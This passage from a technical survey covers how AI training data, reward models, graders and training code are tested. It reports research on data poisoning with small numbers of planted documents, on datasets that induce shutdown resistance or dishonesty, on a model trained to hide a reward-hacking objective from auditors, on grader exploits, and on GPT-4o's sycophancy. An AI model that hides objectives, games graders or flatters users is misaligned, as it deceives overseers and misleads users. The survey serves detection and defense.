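The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 planted documents, but not with 100. The largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this made no clear difference. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's training data. One earlier study had assumed 0.1%, which would have been 260 million tokens, about 600 times as many. Souly and colleagues also poisoned data for fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset, and again found that the number of planted examples mattered more than their share of the data.

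A low percentage of bad documents in the training data is therefore no reassurance, and spot checks are not much better. If 250 planted documents were hidden among 630 million, a random sample of a million would contain at least one of them only about a third of the time, and whoever read the sample would still have to recognize it.

The researchers put the documents directly into the training mix, so the experiment doesn't show how many would have survived a developer's filters. Further training on clean data slowly weakened a second backdoor, which switched the output from English to German. It is still unclear whether 250 documents would be enough for much larger models or more complicated behaviour.

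### Why reading the data is not enough

Even someone who read every document would miss some problems, because a dataset can change a model's behaviour without containing any example of the new behaviour. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic found a dataset for teaching business skills had made Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest. In another known case, training a model on outdated bird names led it to answer as if it were living in the 19th century.

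Researchers had found only a few dozen such datasets, so Ye and colleagues built software to search for more. They picked eight behaviours, such as resisting shutdown, acting distressed or encouraging drunk driving. The software generated or selected sets of about 150 questions and answers, fine-tuned a small model (Qwen3 1.7B) on each set and measured whether the behaviour became more common. It also favoured sets that looked ordinary and whose effect other language models could not predict. Of 9,119 candidates, 6,575 passed a second check by a stronger model. One of these sets contained everyday questions unrelated to distress, but the model trained on it answered criticism with repeated apologies.

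To see whether people could spot the effects, Ye and colleagues showed machine learning researchers 64 of these datasets and asked which of the eight behaviours each would cause. The 21 researchers who passed an attention check made 168 predictions, and 63% were right. Random guessing would have scored 50%, because most of the datasets caused several behaviours and any of them counted as correct. The researchers named the behaviour that the dataset was designed to cause in only 21% of cases, against 12.5% by chance. However, they looked at the data only briefly, spending a median of 2.6 minutes on each dataset and seeing ten examples unless they asked for more.

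OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did better, with 86% of its answers correct and 57% naming the intended behaviour. But when it missed the intended behaviour, it usually answered "resisting shutdown", which 67% of the datasets caused. Giving that answer every time, without reading the data, would have scored 67%, more than the human researchers did. The 57% is therefore the better measure of the model's skill, and is still far above chance.

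Ye and colleagues also tried the datasets on five models besides the original small one, and 72% of the datasets produced the intended side effect in all five. Among the datasets whose effects were hardest to guess, the share was 53%. Many of the effects were modest, and some did not reappear when the researchers repeated the training. The researchers had used software to search for such datasets, so the collection shows that many exist but not how often they occur by accident.

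### Predicting behaviour before training

Testers can discover a side effect of training data by training a model on the data and testing it, but this is expensive and they have to know what to look for. *From Data to Behavior* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proposes predicting side effects without any training, a task named Data2Behavior.

Their method uses activations, the numbers that a network computes internally as it processes text. They run the untrained model (untrained on the new data, that is) over the dataset, record the activations at the last token of each example and average them. Then they ask the same model test questions and add this average to its activations while it answers:

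$$\tilde{a} = a + \alpha\, h$$

Here a is the model's normal activation at a given layer, h is the average for the dataset, and α sets how strongly the data influence the answer. If adding h makes the model output "panda" more often when asked for its favourite animal, the method predicts that training on the data would have the same effect.

Wang and colleagues tried this on four datasets that contained a hidden preference but, after screening by people and language models, no visible reference to it. The table shows how often Qwen3 14B named the preferred thing, in per cent of answers:

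| Hidden preference | Before training | After training | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4 | 30.0 | 25.8 |
| The UK | 5.4 | 11.2 | 13.0 |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4 | 98.4 | 22.0 |
| New York City | 75.8 | 3.4 | 83.0 |

Neither a keyword search nor a reading by GPT-4o detected any of the four hidden preferences. The new method predicted the effect of training well for pandas and the UK. For Reagan it predicted a moderate increase, but training produced an almost total one. For New York it predicted an increase, but the figure fell. Fine-tuning on ordinary data also lowered the New York figure, to 0.8%, so the drop probably had little to do with the hidden preference.

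Choosing α is a further problem. Wang and colleagues tried values from 0 to 8 and reported the best result, but a developer who has not yet trained the model may not know which value works best. The datasets also consisted entirely of biased examples, while real ones would mix them with normal data. The method's main advantage is that it takes less processor time than training. For the panda data, a prediction took 449 seconds and training took 2,519. At this stage, the method could help developers decide which datasets to examine more closely, but a reassuring prediction would not justify skipping the tests after training.

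Wang and colleagues had to name the behaviour they were looking for, but the method in *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) does not require this. Bhalla and colleagues studied the pairs of chosen and rejected answers in Dolci, the post-training data that Ai2 released with Olmo 3. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations down into features, many of which correspond to recognizable concepts, such as a refusal or a religious topic. They grouped related features and calculated which groups were more active in the chosen answers than in the rejected ones. The concepts in those groups should become more common in the model's answers after training.

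They then trained Llama 3.1 8B on the pairs and compared its answers before and after. For features across the whole dataset, the predictions agreed closely with the measured changes (R² = 0.9, where 1 is perfect agreement). For features tied to a particular kind of question, agreement was weaker (R² = 0.58), partly because such questions often made up only about 0.1% of the data. Both figures are for prompts from Dolci, so they are weaker evidence of how the model behaves on other prompts.

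The analysis also found unintended patterns in the data. In some pairs the chosen answer complied with an unsafe request, and after training the model refused fewer harmful requests on standard tests. Other examples rewarded flattery in answers about physics, or knowledge of which benchmark a question came from. The benchmark examples would be hard to find with a 13-word check if they discuss a benchmark without quoting it.

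Some problems were hard to remove even after they had been found. Bhalla and colleagues filtered examples of questionable fan fiction out of the preference pairs, but the trained model still wrote somewhat more of it than before. They found many more such examples in the data for an earlier stage of Olmo's post-training. Someone who checks only one stage's dataset may therefore see little improvement even after cleaning it properly.

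### Tracing a failure back to its examples

Testers can also trace a strange answer back to the data that caused it. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) built a tool for this, TURF, and applied it to Tülu 3, a version of Llama 3.1 whose post-training data Ai2 has published.

TURF has a language model write ten short descriptions of every question in the training data and ten of every answer, such as "uses formal vocabulary" or "provides code". It sorts the question descriptions into 25,000 groups of similar meaning. When a user gets a bad answer, TURF identifies what is wrong with it, retrieves the 1,000 most similar descriptions of training answers and counts which groups the corresponding questions fall into. If one group dominates and the user's question also belongs to it, that kind of question is the likely trigger for the bad answer.

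Tülu 3 sometimes wrote program code when a user had only asked a question in elaborate language. TURF found that 831 of the 1,000 most similar training answers were to formally worded questions. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in the data, and 85% of these uses come from a single coding dataset. Tülu 3 also sometimes claimed that Ai2 had made other companies' models. Murray and colleagues trace this to 220 of the 940,000 training examples, which were about the model's own identity.

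Such a correlation does not prove that the examples caused the fault, so Murray and colleagues tested another case by retraining the model. Tülu 3 would deny that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Its training data included about 250 questions with false premises, such as when James Watt invented the aeroplane, each with an answer that rejected the premise. The model had apparently learned to reject questions because of their form. When they removed some of these examples, or added similar questions with true premises and correct answers, the error became less common. The retrained models still rejected more than 90% of the false premises.

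All 250 examples were correct, but the set lacked counterexamples, and checking documents one at a time could not have revealed this. Faults of this kind can also distort benchmark scores. Murray and colleagues rewrote 1,500 reasoning problems in the layout of Tülu 3's data-extraction exercises without changing their content. Tülu 3's answers became 70% shorter on average and its accuracy fell by 14%, while another model, Qwen2 7B, was hardly affected.

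TURF requires access to the training data. Murray and colleagues searched only the examples that the model learned to imitate. They did not trace faults to the later stages of training, where preferences and rewards can strengthen or weaken what the model has learned.

### An audit with and without the data

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes an experiment that is relevant to how much access to the training data helps an auditor, although it had a broader purpose. One group of researchers gave a model a hidden objective, and four other teams tried to discover it.

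The first group made up 52 biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents describing all 52 and then taught it to exploit 47 of them. The model exploited the other five too, which suggests that it had learned a general aim of pleasing reward models. The group also trained it not to admit this aim.

The auditing teams knew only that something was wrong. After investigating freely, they received one example of the odd behaviour and had to explain its cause and list other behaviours with the same cause. The three teams with access to both the model and a sample of its training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only query the model, failed. The successful teams made their breakthrough when they found the small part of the data that described the biases. In the fastest team, one researcher found it in 90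 minutes.

That researcher had used a sparse autoencoder to look for suspicious concepts inside the model. Anthropic later found that an ordinary search of the training data by meaning, with the same search phrase, found the documents equally well. The autoencoder worked better when the auditor started from a symptom, such as an omelette recipe with chocolate. Searching the data for this recipe returned only other recipes, but the features active while the model wrote it included some about biases of reward models. The researchers switched these features on and off and showed that the features contributed to the model adding chocolate.

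The game shows that training data can contain a decisive clue and that auditors can find it quickly, but it is weak evidence of how useful data access is in general. If access had made no difference and exactly one of the four teams was going to fail, the chance that it would be the team without the data was still one in four. That team also lacked access to the model's internals, so its failure could be due to either restriction. And the data contained documents that spelled out the biases, which Anthropic says auditors cannot expect in real life. A better experiment would randomly assign many teams to four conditions: data only, internals only, both or neither.

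Later work has made such models more widely available but has not run this comparison. Researchers rebuilt the model with the hidden objective from Llama 3.3 70B, whose weights are public, but did not repeat the contest between teams. AuditBench, which Sheshadri and colleagues published in 2026, contains 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours that it does not disclose when asked. An AI agent that investigated them with different sets of tools had more success with models trained on documents about the behaviour than with models trained on examples of it. The 2025 game relied on documents about the behaviour, so it may have been one of the easier cases. AuditBench tests audits of models that have already been trained. Ye and colleagues offer their 6,575 datasets as the counterpart for auditors who have the training data and want to predict its effects before anyone trains a model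 on it.

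## Testing the training program: the objective and the code

Good data can still produce a bad model if the training program is faulty. The objective may be wrong, for example because it rewards flattery more than correct answers, or the code may implement the right objective incorrectly. For instance, a program meant to teach complete replies might skip the token that ends each reply, so the model never learns to stop. These two kinds of fault need different tests, because code that correctly implements a bad objective will pass every check of the code.

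### Scoring the reward model

When people's preferences guide reinforcement learning, the objective comes largely from a reward model. Developers usually train it on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one chosen and one rejected, and turn its scores for the two into a probability:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}}$$

Here r₁ and r₂ are the scores of answers y₁ and y₂, and p is the probability that y₁ is better. If an answer with the right date scores 2 and one with a wrong date scores 1, then p = 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72) ≈ 0.73. Training raises this probability for the answers that people or other judges chose.

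The standard test of a reward model measures its accuracy, which is how often it gives the better answer the higher score in new pairs where the better answer is known. Guessing gives 50%. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) made the test harder by setting one right answer against three wrong ones, which lowers the accuracy of guessing to 25%. About 70% of its 1,865 prompts came from unreleased conversations between people and chatbots, and the researchers made sure that the prompts did not overlap with 20 common benchmarks.

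The test covers factual accuracy, mathematics, safety, staying on topic and precise instructions such as "Answer without the letter u". A sixth part, "Ties", has questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. Every right answer should score higher than every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong should be larger than any gap among the right answers. If red scores 5, green 2 and brown 1, the order is acceptable, but replacing "green" with "red" would raise the score by 3 points and replacing "brown" with "green" by only 1, so training would mostly teach the model to say "red".

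Reward models typically scored about 20 points lower on this test than on the original RewardBench. The best one in the 2025 results averaged 84.1% but scored only 66.3% on precise instructions. For factual questions, two language models had to agree on whether an answer was accurate, and the researchers only spot-checked the verdicts, so the answer key could still contain errors that both models make. The researchers checked every mathematics item by hand because software often fails to extract the final answer correctly.

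### Why an accurate reward model can train badly

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-N sampling, in which a language model writes N answers and the reward model picks one. Malik and colleagues generated 16 answers to each question from seven benchmarks and had each of 113 reward models pick one. The reward models' accuracy on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.87 with the quality of their choices. RewardBench 2 is a similar task, since it also involves picking the best of several finished answers.

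Reinforcement learning is a harder test, because the model changes in response to the scores and starts producing answers unlike those in the benchmark. Malik and colleagues trained the same 8-billion-weight model with 17 different reward models, using a common algorithm, PPO. The model initially averaged 54.1 on nine tasks, and a simpler method of learning from the same preferences raised that to 60.3. PPO led to about the same score with reward models whose accuracy ranged from 49.8% to 68.5%, so accuracy made hardly any difference within that range.

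Some of the most accurate reward models did worse. A reward model built from a different starting model than the one being trained often brought no improvement. Results also dropped when the reward model's training prompts differed from those used in the reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own starting model instead of downloading that reward model. They tested only one small model, and only reward models that shared its tokenizer, so the pattern may not hold in other settings.

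An earlier paper, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), found that among the top reward models of the time, those with higher scores on the original RewardBench tended to give worse results after reinforcement learning. One possible reason is that developers had tuned their reward models to that benchmark. Malik and colleagues saw a hint of this when they compared scores on the old and new benchmarks, which agreed less closely for other developers' reward models than for those they had trained themselves.

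Accuracy also doesn't measure the size of the gaps between scores. A reward model that gives four answers 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53 in the right order is perfectly accurate, but its scores rate the answers as almost equally good. Unless the training program rescales the scores, the model being trained will learn slowly. A report on a reward model should include the spread of its scores on answers from the model it will be used to train, and the results of a short trial run of that training.

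### Faulty graders and training environments

An agent learns tasks with a checkable result in a training environment. The environment consists of a task, files, tools and a grader, which is the program that decides the reward. Any of these can be faulty. For example, if a grader counts a coding task as solved whenever the test run ends without an error code, a model can earn full reward with one line that ends the program before the first test starts. A mathematics grader can also reject a correct answer, such as "1/2" when it expects "0.5".

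Testers can check a grader before training by giving it submissions whose right verdict they already know: correct solutions in several formats, plausible wrong ones, empty ones and deliberate cheats. Suppose the grader rejects 10 of 200 correct solutions (5%) and accepts 4 of 200 wrong ones (2%). Accepting 2% of wrong solutions might be harmless in a benchmark, but in reinforcement learning it can be the more serious of the two errors, because training makes the model repeat whatever scores well. If all four of those wrong solutions use the same trick and the model produces it during training, the trick may soon appear in most of its answers.

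A grader's error rate measured before training can be far lower than its error rate on later answers, because the model may learn new ways to fool it. Developers should therefore read high-scoring answers during training and test the grader on a new set of cheating answers whenever they find a new trick. They should also test the environment by checking that a reference solution gets full reward and an agent that does nothing gets none.

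### The sycophancy rollback

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in unusual detail how a model trained on a badly chosen objective reached users. On 25 April 2025, the company finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to the company's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

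OpenAI trains its models on a weighted combination of reward signals, and the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. A calculation with invented numbers shows how that can happen:

| Answer | Primary reward | User rating | Total at weights 0.8 and 0.2 | Total at weights 0.5 and 0.5 |
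|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Flattering | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.70 |

Both signals score each answer as they did before, but under the new weights flattery earns the higher combined reward, so testing each signal on its own would have found nothing new. OpenAI had tested the update's changes one by one, and each had looked beneficial. It calls its explanation an early assessment and reports no experiment in which it removed the changes one at a time, so it is uncertain how much the user ratings contributed to the problem.

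The tests before release missed the problem. The offline evaluations looked good, but none of those used for release decisions measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway because users in a small A/B test had liked it. That test counted thumbs-up ratings, among other things, and the update had trained the model to earn them, so the model was likely to do well.

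OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, to let behaviour problems block a release even when the A/B results are good, and in some cases to try out models with volunteers before release. The new tests should catch this failure if it returns. Judging every release partly by measurements not used in training, such as ratings from subject experts, would help more with failures nobody has thought of yet.

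### Checking each part of the code

Engineers usually judge whether training code works by watching the loss, a number that falls as the model gives higher probabilities to the tokens it is trained to predict. *Beyond Loss and Accuracy*, a conference talk by Jiang and Huang (2026), criticized such signals as coarse, noisy and sampled only periodically. A falling loss shows that the model is fitting the tokens it receives, but those may be the wrong tokens, and the file saved at the end may differ from the trained model.

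Wen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Plumbline*, describe a system that Amazon uses to test training code before its teams start long runs with a newly released model. Its basic rule is that the code under test must never produce the reference against which it is judged. Each part of a run gets its own check:

| Part | What the check compares | Required agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Software versions | Installed versions with those the framework declares | Exact |
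| Communication between processors | Results of joint operations with results worked out by formula | Exact on every processor |
| Data preparation | Tokens and loss mask with those made from the official template and tokenizer | Exact for every row |
| Building and loading | The loaded model with the official release | Exact |
| Saving and resuming | The state after a restart with the state when saved | Every bit |
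| Export | The exported weights with the original ones, after a step at learning rate 0 | Every bit |
| Optimizer step | The loss and the weight update with a recalculation in higher precision | Exact or within rounding |
| One training step | The gradients with those from the model's own published code | Within four times the noise |
| Whole run | The run's records with the published recipe | Recipe followed, training stable |

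(The loss mask marks the tokens from which the model should learn, usually its own replies and not the user's questions.)

To test loading, the software first fills every weight with NaN ("not a number"), so any weight the loader skips is still NaN afterward. To test exporting, it trains the model for one step at a learning rate of 0, which changes nothing, so any difference in the exported file must come from the saving or conversion. Where a check's tolerance for rounding could hide a fault, the software plants that fault in a copy of the data, and the check passes only if it detects the fault.

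A coding agent chooses and runs the checks, but it cannot change the rules for passing. A person approves its plan and confirms every problem. When something fails, the agent looks for the cause by repeating the checks on a smaller scale. One run on eight machines stopped because it requested hundreds of gigabytes of memory at once. The agent reproduced the failure on a single machine in about three minutes and traced it to an operation whose memory use grew much faster than the length of the text. A formula for the operation's memory use matched all 16 logged requests exactly.

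### How the gradient check works

Most parts of a run have one correct output, but the main calculation does not, because processors round numbers differently depending on how they divide the work. Wen and colleagues therefore needed a tolerance for small differences when comparing gradients. A gradient contains one number for each weight, which measures how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. The training program uses these numbers to update the weights.

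The reference gradients come from the model's official code, usually the version in Hugging Face's library. It runs on an ordinary processor in 32-bit numbers, one document at a time, so it shares none of the framework's fast GPU routines or its methods for splitting up the work. To save time, both versions contain only the first layers of the model, with at least one layer of every type. The check then computes, for each group of weights:

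$$s = \frac{\lVert g - g_{\text{ref}}\rVert}{\lVert g_{\text{ref}}\rVert}$$

Here g is the gradient from the framework, g_ref is the reference, and the double bars mean the length of a list of numbers, which is the square root of the sum of their squares. If g_ref = (3, 4) and g = (3, 5), the difference is (0, 1), which has length 1. The length of g_ref is 5, so s = 1/5 = 0.2.

The check compares s with two noise floors. F₁ is the value of s between two identical runs of the framework, and F₂ is the value of s between the reference in 16-bit and in 32-bit numbers. A group fails if s is more than four times the larger floor. With F₁ = 0.01 and F₂ = 0.03, the limit is 4 × 0.03 = 0.12, so a group with s = 0.2 fails.

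One real fault was much larger. When the framework split DeepSeek-V4-Flash across eight processors, it added up certain gradients twice, making them eight times their correct size. For those weights alone, s = (8 − 1)/1 = 7. But s is calculated for a whole group of weights, so an error in some of them may have little effect on it. If the gradient of the affected weights had been only 1% as long as their whole group's gradient, s would have been about 0.07, which is below the limit in the example above.

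Wen and colleagues chose the factor of four and then examined results from three models. Runs without a known defect stayed at or below 3.44 times the larger noise floor, so false alarms should be rare, though the margin is small. Steps that had a known defect and failed were at 4.35 times or more. This is little evidence about missed faults, because a step fails only if it is above 4 times the floor.

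### 61 problems, 32 of them silent

In September and October 2026, Wen and colleagues applied the checks to five models and three training frameworks, in 13 combinations. They found 61 problems:

| What went wrong | Problems | Of these, silent | Mostly found first by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens or loss mask differed from the official release | 12 | 11 | Data check |
| Layers failed when split up, packed with several documents or run with other routines | 14 | 6 | Gradient check |
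| Training failed at certain text lengths | 9 | 1 | Whole runs |
| Weight updates were lost or misapplied | 7 | 4 | Several checks |
| A resumed run differed from the saved one | 5 | 5 | Save-and-resume check |
| Conversion altered the model | 10 | 5 | Export check |
| Jobs on several machines hung or did not start | 4 | 0 | Whole runs |

Checks against a reference were the first to find 29 of the 32 silent problems. Reading the code found two, and whole runs found only one. At least 16 of the silent problems were in runs that passed their whole-run checks, so anyone who looked only at those results would have continued. Whole runs were still worth doing because they were the first to reveal 20 of the 29 problems that were not silent, such as crashes and hangs.

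Some of the silent faults would have been hard to notice even in the finished model. The loss mask for GLM-5.3-Flash left out the token that ends a reply, as in the example at the start of this section. The same model's optimizer lost its step count when a run resumed. The resumed run's loss then differed by up to 3.7% from that of an uninterrupted run, whereas uninterrupted runs differed from each other by at most 0.02%. Without those repeated runs, an engineer could easily have mistaken the 3.7% difference for random variation.

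Of the 61 problems, 42 have been fixed in or reported to the software projects concerned, and Amazon was the first to raise only eight of these. The other 34 were already known but still present in the versions Amazon tested. Checking the lists of known faults for the exact versions in use would be an easy first step for any team.

The 61 problems include only those that the checks or the agent found. Nobody has counted the ones they missed, so "29 of 32" is not a detection rate. To estimate one, independent testers would have to plant many kinds of faults without telling the system's developers what they were.

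### Two silent faults in detail

The first fault occurred while a framework was loading gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. The model contains 32 "experts", sub-networks of which only some are active for each token. The framework transposed one matrix in every expert, which means that it swapped rows and columns:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1 & 2\\ 3 & 4\end{pmatrix} \rightarrow \begin{pmatrix}1 & 3\\ 2 & 4\end{pmatrix}$$

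A mistake like this usually stops the program at once, because a matrix with, for example, 3 rows and 5 columns no longer fits after its rows and columns are swapped. These matrices were square, so they still fitted and no error appeared, even though most of the numbers were in the wrong place.

The training run began with a loss of 17.08, whereas a correctly loaded model began at 1.48. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the right token, averaged over many tokens. A loss of 1.48 corresponds to a typical probability of e^(−1.48) ≈ 0.23, and a loss of 17.08 to about 1 in 26 million. The model therefore did worse than if it had given equal probability to each of 200,000 tokens, which would produce a loss of 12.2.

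Then the loss fell, because training was repairing some of the damage, and the run passed its whole-run check. That check only tests whether training follows its recipe and stays stable, and Wen and colleagues did not yet use the value of the loss to judge a run. The agent found the fault by reading the conversion code, and the gradient check confirmed it. Measuring the loss before the first update and comparing it with the original model's loss on the same text would also have revealed the fault.

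The second fault was in the weight updates. To save memory, one configuration kept its weights only in bf16, a 16-bit format that covers a huge range of sizes but has few significant digits. Between 1/64 and 1/32, the numbers it can represent are 1/8192 apart, or about 0.00012. A weight of roughly 0.02 lies in this range. The learning rate was 0.000005, and with AdamW, the optimizer in use, a typical update is about as large as the learning rate:

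- The weight nearest to 0.02 that bf16 can store is 0.020020.
- The next larger one is 0.020142.
- Adding the update gives 0.020020 + 0.000005 = 0.020025.
- This is far closer to 0.020020 than to 0.020142, so the computer rounds it back to 0.020020.

The weight has not changed. After 25 updates in the same direction it should have risen by 0.000125, enough to reach the next bf16 number, but the computer rounds after every update and loses all 25. Smaller weights are less affected because bf16 numbers are closer together near zero. Below about 0.002, an update of 0.000005 is large enough to change the weight.

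In Amazon's test, 92% of the sampled weights that should have changed stayed the same. The loss looked normal, presumably because the model could still learn something through the remaining weights. The usual remedy is to keep a second copy of the weights in 32-bit numbers and apply the updates to that copy. Near 0.02, 32-bit numbers are only about 0.000000002 apart. The second copy takes more memory, which the configuration was meant to save.

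### Learning rules from healthy runs

Plumbline needs a trusted reference for every part. In *Training with Confidence*, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) presented TrainCheck, which instead learns from programs known to work. They first studied 88 silent training errors with known causes. Users' own code caused 32% of them and frameworks another 32%, followed by mathematical routines and hardware at 12% each. A team that uses a well-tested framework therefore still has to test its own code.

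A bug in the 2022 training of BLOOM inspired the tool. BLOOM has 176 billion weights and was trained on 384 processors. Most of its layers were split among several processors, but each processor held a full copy of some small ones. The training program was supposed to limit unusually large gradients in the same way for every copy, but it did so only on the first processor, so the copies slowly drifted apart. The loss looked normal, and developers noticed the drift after ten days, while looking into another error. When Jiang and colleagues reproduced the bug in a small model and merged the copies, the loss on test data was 2.7% higher after 2,000 steps and 4.7% higher after 4,000.

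TrainCheck records what happens inside short, correct runs, such as the official examples that come with a framework, and looks for rules that always hold under a recognizable condition. For BLOOM, the rule was that if a weight is copied rather than split, all its copies must be equal. TrainCheck could learn this rule using only two processors and a small model. It then monitors the real run and reports any violation. In a reproduction of the BLOOM bug, it reported a violation one step after the fault first took effect.

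Jiang and colleagues tested TrainCheck on 20 real silent errors, six of them from their earlier study. It detected 18, each within one training step. Programs that monitor the loss, the accuracy and the size of the gradients detected two, and a tool that checks the dimensions of arrays detected one. TrainCheck missed an error that ended training too early, because each step was correct, and another that affected only the saved file. It also revealed six previously unknown bugs. Jiang and colleagues excluded choices such as a poor learning rate from its scope.

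### Comparing many processors with one

TTrace, discussed earlier, tests whether a training program does the same thing on many processors as on one. It gives both versions the same starting weights and data and runs a single training step on each. It then reassembles the intermediate results that are spread over different processors and compares them with those from the single processor.

Like Plumbline's gradient check, *TTrace* has to separate faults from rounding errors. It runs the single-processor version twice, the second time with random changes to the input about as large as a rounding error. The differences between the two runs indicate how much harmless rounding errors grow as they pass through the layers. In the examples shown, real bugs caused errors around 100 times as large as the number format's basic rounding error, while ordinary rounding stayed near that level.

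A faulty layer also corrupts the outputs of the correct layers after it. To isolate the fault, TTrace can replace each layer's input with new values that are identical in both versions, so that only the faulty layer's output differs. For one bug, the whole comparison took 54 seconds, while the loss took 4,000 steps, or 6 hours and 40 minutes, to differ by 3%.

The single-processor version has to fit on one processor, so for a large model the tester needs a smaller copy. A fault that occurs only at full size can escape. The same is true of any mistake that both versions share, for example a wrong formula in a layer. Wen and colleagues raise this objection against comparisons within one framework in general: when the code for a new model is wrong, every setting that uses it will be wrong in the same way. (They also mention a newer version of the tool, called nnTrace.)

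### Testing a model before it trains

*torchtest2* (Gwardys, 2026) needs the least computation of these tools. It runs up to 18 checks on an untrained model and one batch of data, typically in about a second, and needs no earlier run for comparison. It checks, for instance, whether every weight receives a gradient, whether the optimizer covers all the weights and whether each part of the input affects the output. It also compares the initial loss with the loss expected from guessing. For ten equally likely classes, the initial loss should be about ln 10 ≈ 2.3, and a much higher value suggests that the model's initial predictions are far too confident.

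Another check replaces one example in the batch and tests whether the outputs for the others change, which they should not. It revealed a bug in GCViT, an image model from a popular library, whose output for one picture depended slightly on the other pictures in the batch. The tool also found language models that ignored the mask that marks padding tokens.

Gwardys tested the tool by planting bugs in 191 models of kinds not used to develop it. The tool detected 78% of 2,561 planted bugs, compared with 48% for a program that monitors training and 22% for the popular check that a model can memorize a single batch. It also flagged 11 of the 191 unmodified models as faulty, though most of those alarms pointed to real problems.

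The figures for real bugs are much lower. Gwardys looked at 28 bug reports from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. Thirteen were crashes, six were questions and nine were silent bugs. The tool could in principle find three of those nine, and three of the 18 silent errors from TrainCheck's collection, which makes 6 of 27, or 22%. The earlier figure of 78% applies to faults inside the model's own code, but most of the real ones were elsewhere, such as in the training loop, the data handling or the communication between processors. Gwardys also worked on a laptop with small models, so a developer of a large language model would have to test a reduced copy.

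### What each tool would see

| Tool | Compares the program with | Detects well | Cannot detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plumbline | Official files, the model's own code and independent recalculations | Faults in data preparation, loading, saving and single steps | Faults in the reference itself; slow faults that leave a run stable |
| TrainCheck | Rules learned from correct runs | Missing or misordered operations, copies that drift apart | Faults that break no learned rule; poor settings |
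| TTrace | The same model on one processor | Mistakes in splitting work among processors | Mistakes that both versions share |
| torchtest2 | General rules for any neural network | Disconnected layers, ignored inputs, mixed-up examples | Faults outside the model |

Nobody has run all four tools on the same set of faults, but their designs allow some predictions for the two faults described in detail above. TTrace would miss the transposed matrices because it gives both versions the same weights and so never tests whether they were loaded correctly. TrainCheck would probably also miss them, since every processor would hold the same wrong matrix. The initial-loss check in torchtest2 is meant for untrained models, and Gwardys advises skipping it for pretrained ones, so it would probably not be run on a pretrained model, even one that starts out worse than random.

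The lost updates are no easier to detect. TrainCheck and torchtest2 check that an optimizer step changes the weights, but they check whole blocks, so a block passes even if only 8% of its weights change. TTrace compares the training run with a single-processor version, which would lose the same updates if it used the same 16-bit setting. Plumbline avoids both problems by recalculating each update in higher precision.

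Plumbline defines the correct loss as the average error on the tokens from which the model should learn. This definition fits training on worked examples, but in reinforcement learning the loss also depends on rewards, and on probabilities that a separate serving engine may have computed slightly differently. The checks for loading, saving and exporting would still apply, but testers would need another independent calculation of the loss. They could begin with a few short answers whose rewards and weight updates they can work out by hand.

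## Testing the frameworks, hardware and serving engines

Training code and applications run on frameworks that thousands of other projects share, so a fault in a framework can affect all of them. The frameworks depend on compilers and processors, which can also be faulty. Testers look for these faults mainly with differential testing, metamorphic testing and fuzzing.

### Comparing, transforming and generating inputs

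Differential testing runs the same computation on two implementations and compares the results. PyTorch, for example, can run a model's code as written or first compile it into a faster version. *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that was meant to make PyTorch replace additions with multiplications. For x = 3, the expression x + x should have given 3 × 3 = 9, but the compiled version still added the numbers and returned 6. Comparing this result with the uncompiled version's reveals the fault without anyone having to work out the right answer by hand.

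Metamorphic testing, as in the earlier sine example, needs only one implementation because it checks a relation between outputs. For example, swapping a and b must not change a × b, a rule that PyTorch's compiler once broke. But the tester has to be sure that the rule applies to the function being tested. The same test would report a fault in a correct remainder function, because dividing 7 by 3 leaves a remainder of 1, while dividing 3 by 7 leaves 3.

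Fuzzing generates many unusual inputs, such as empty arrays, infinite values or negative settings. One PyTorch function, which places a list of numbers on the diagonal of a matrix, gave wrong results after compilation only when one setting was negative, a case few people would think to test by hand. But fuzzing doesn't supply the correct outputs, so unless the program crashes, the tester still needs one of the other two techniques to recognize a fault.

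### When both sides agree on a wrong answer

Any differential test, including TTrace, misses a bug when both implementations share the faulty code. Suppose a function for averages divides by one less than the number of values, so it returns 4 instead of 2 for the values 1 and 3. If the implementations for ordinary processors (CPUs) and graphics processors (GPUs) both call this function, both return 4 and the comparison shows no difference.

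*LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* presents TransFuzz, a tool that found 31 previously unknown silent faults in PyTorch. Comparing CPU and GPU results would have missed 30 of them. In the examples the paper explains, the program behaved the same way on both processors. For instance, one function wrongly changed a global setting whether it ran on a CPU or a GPU.

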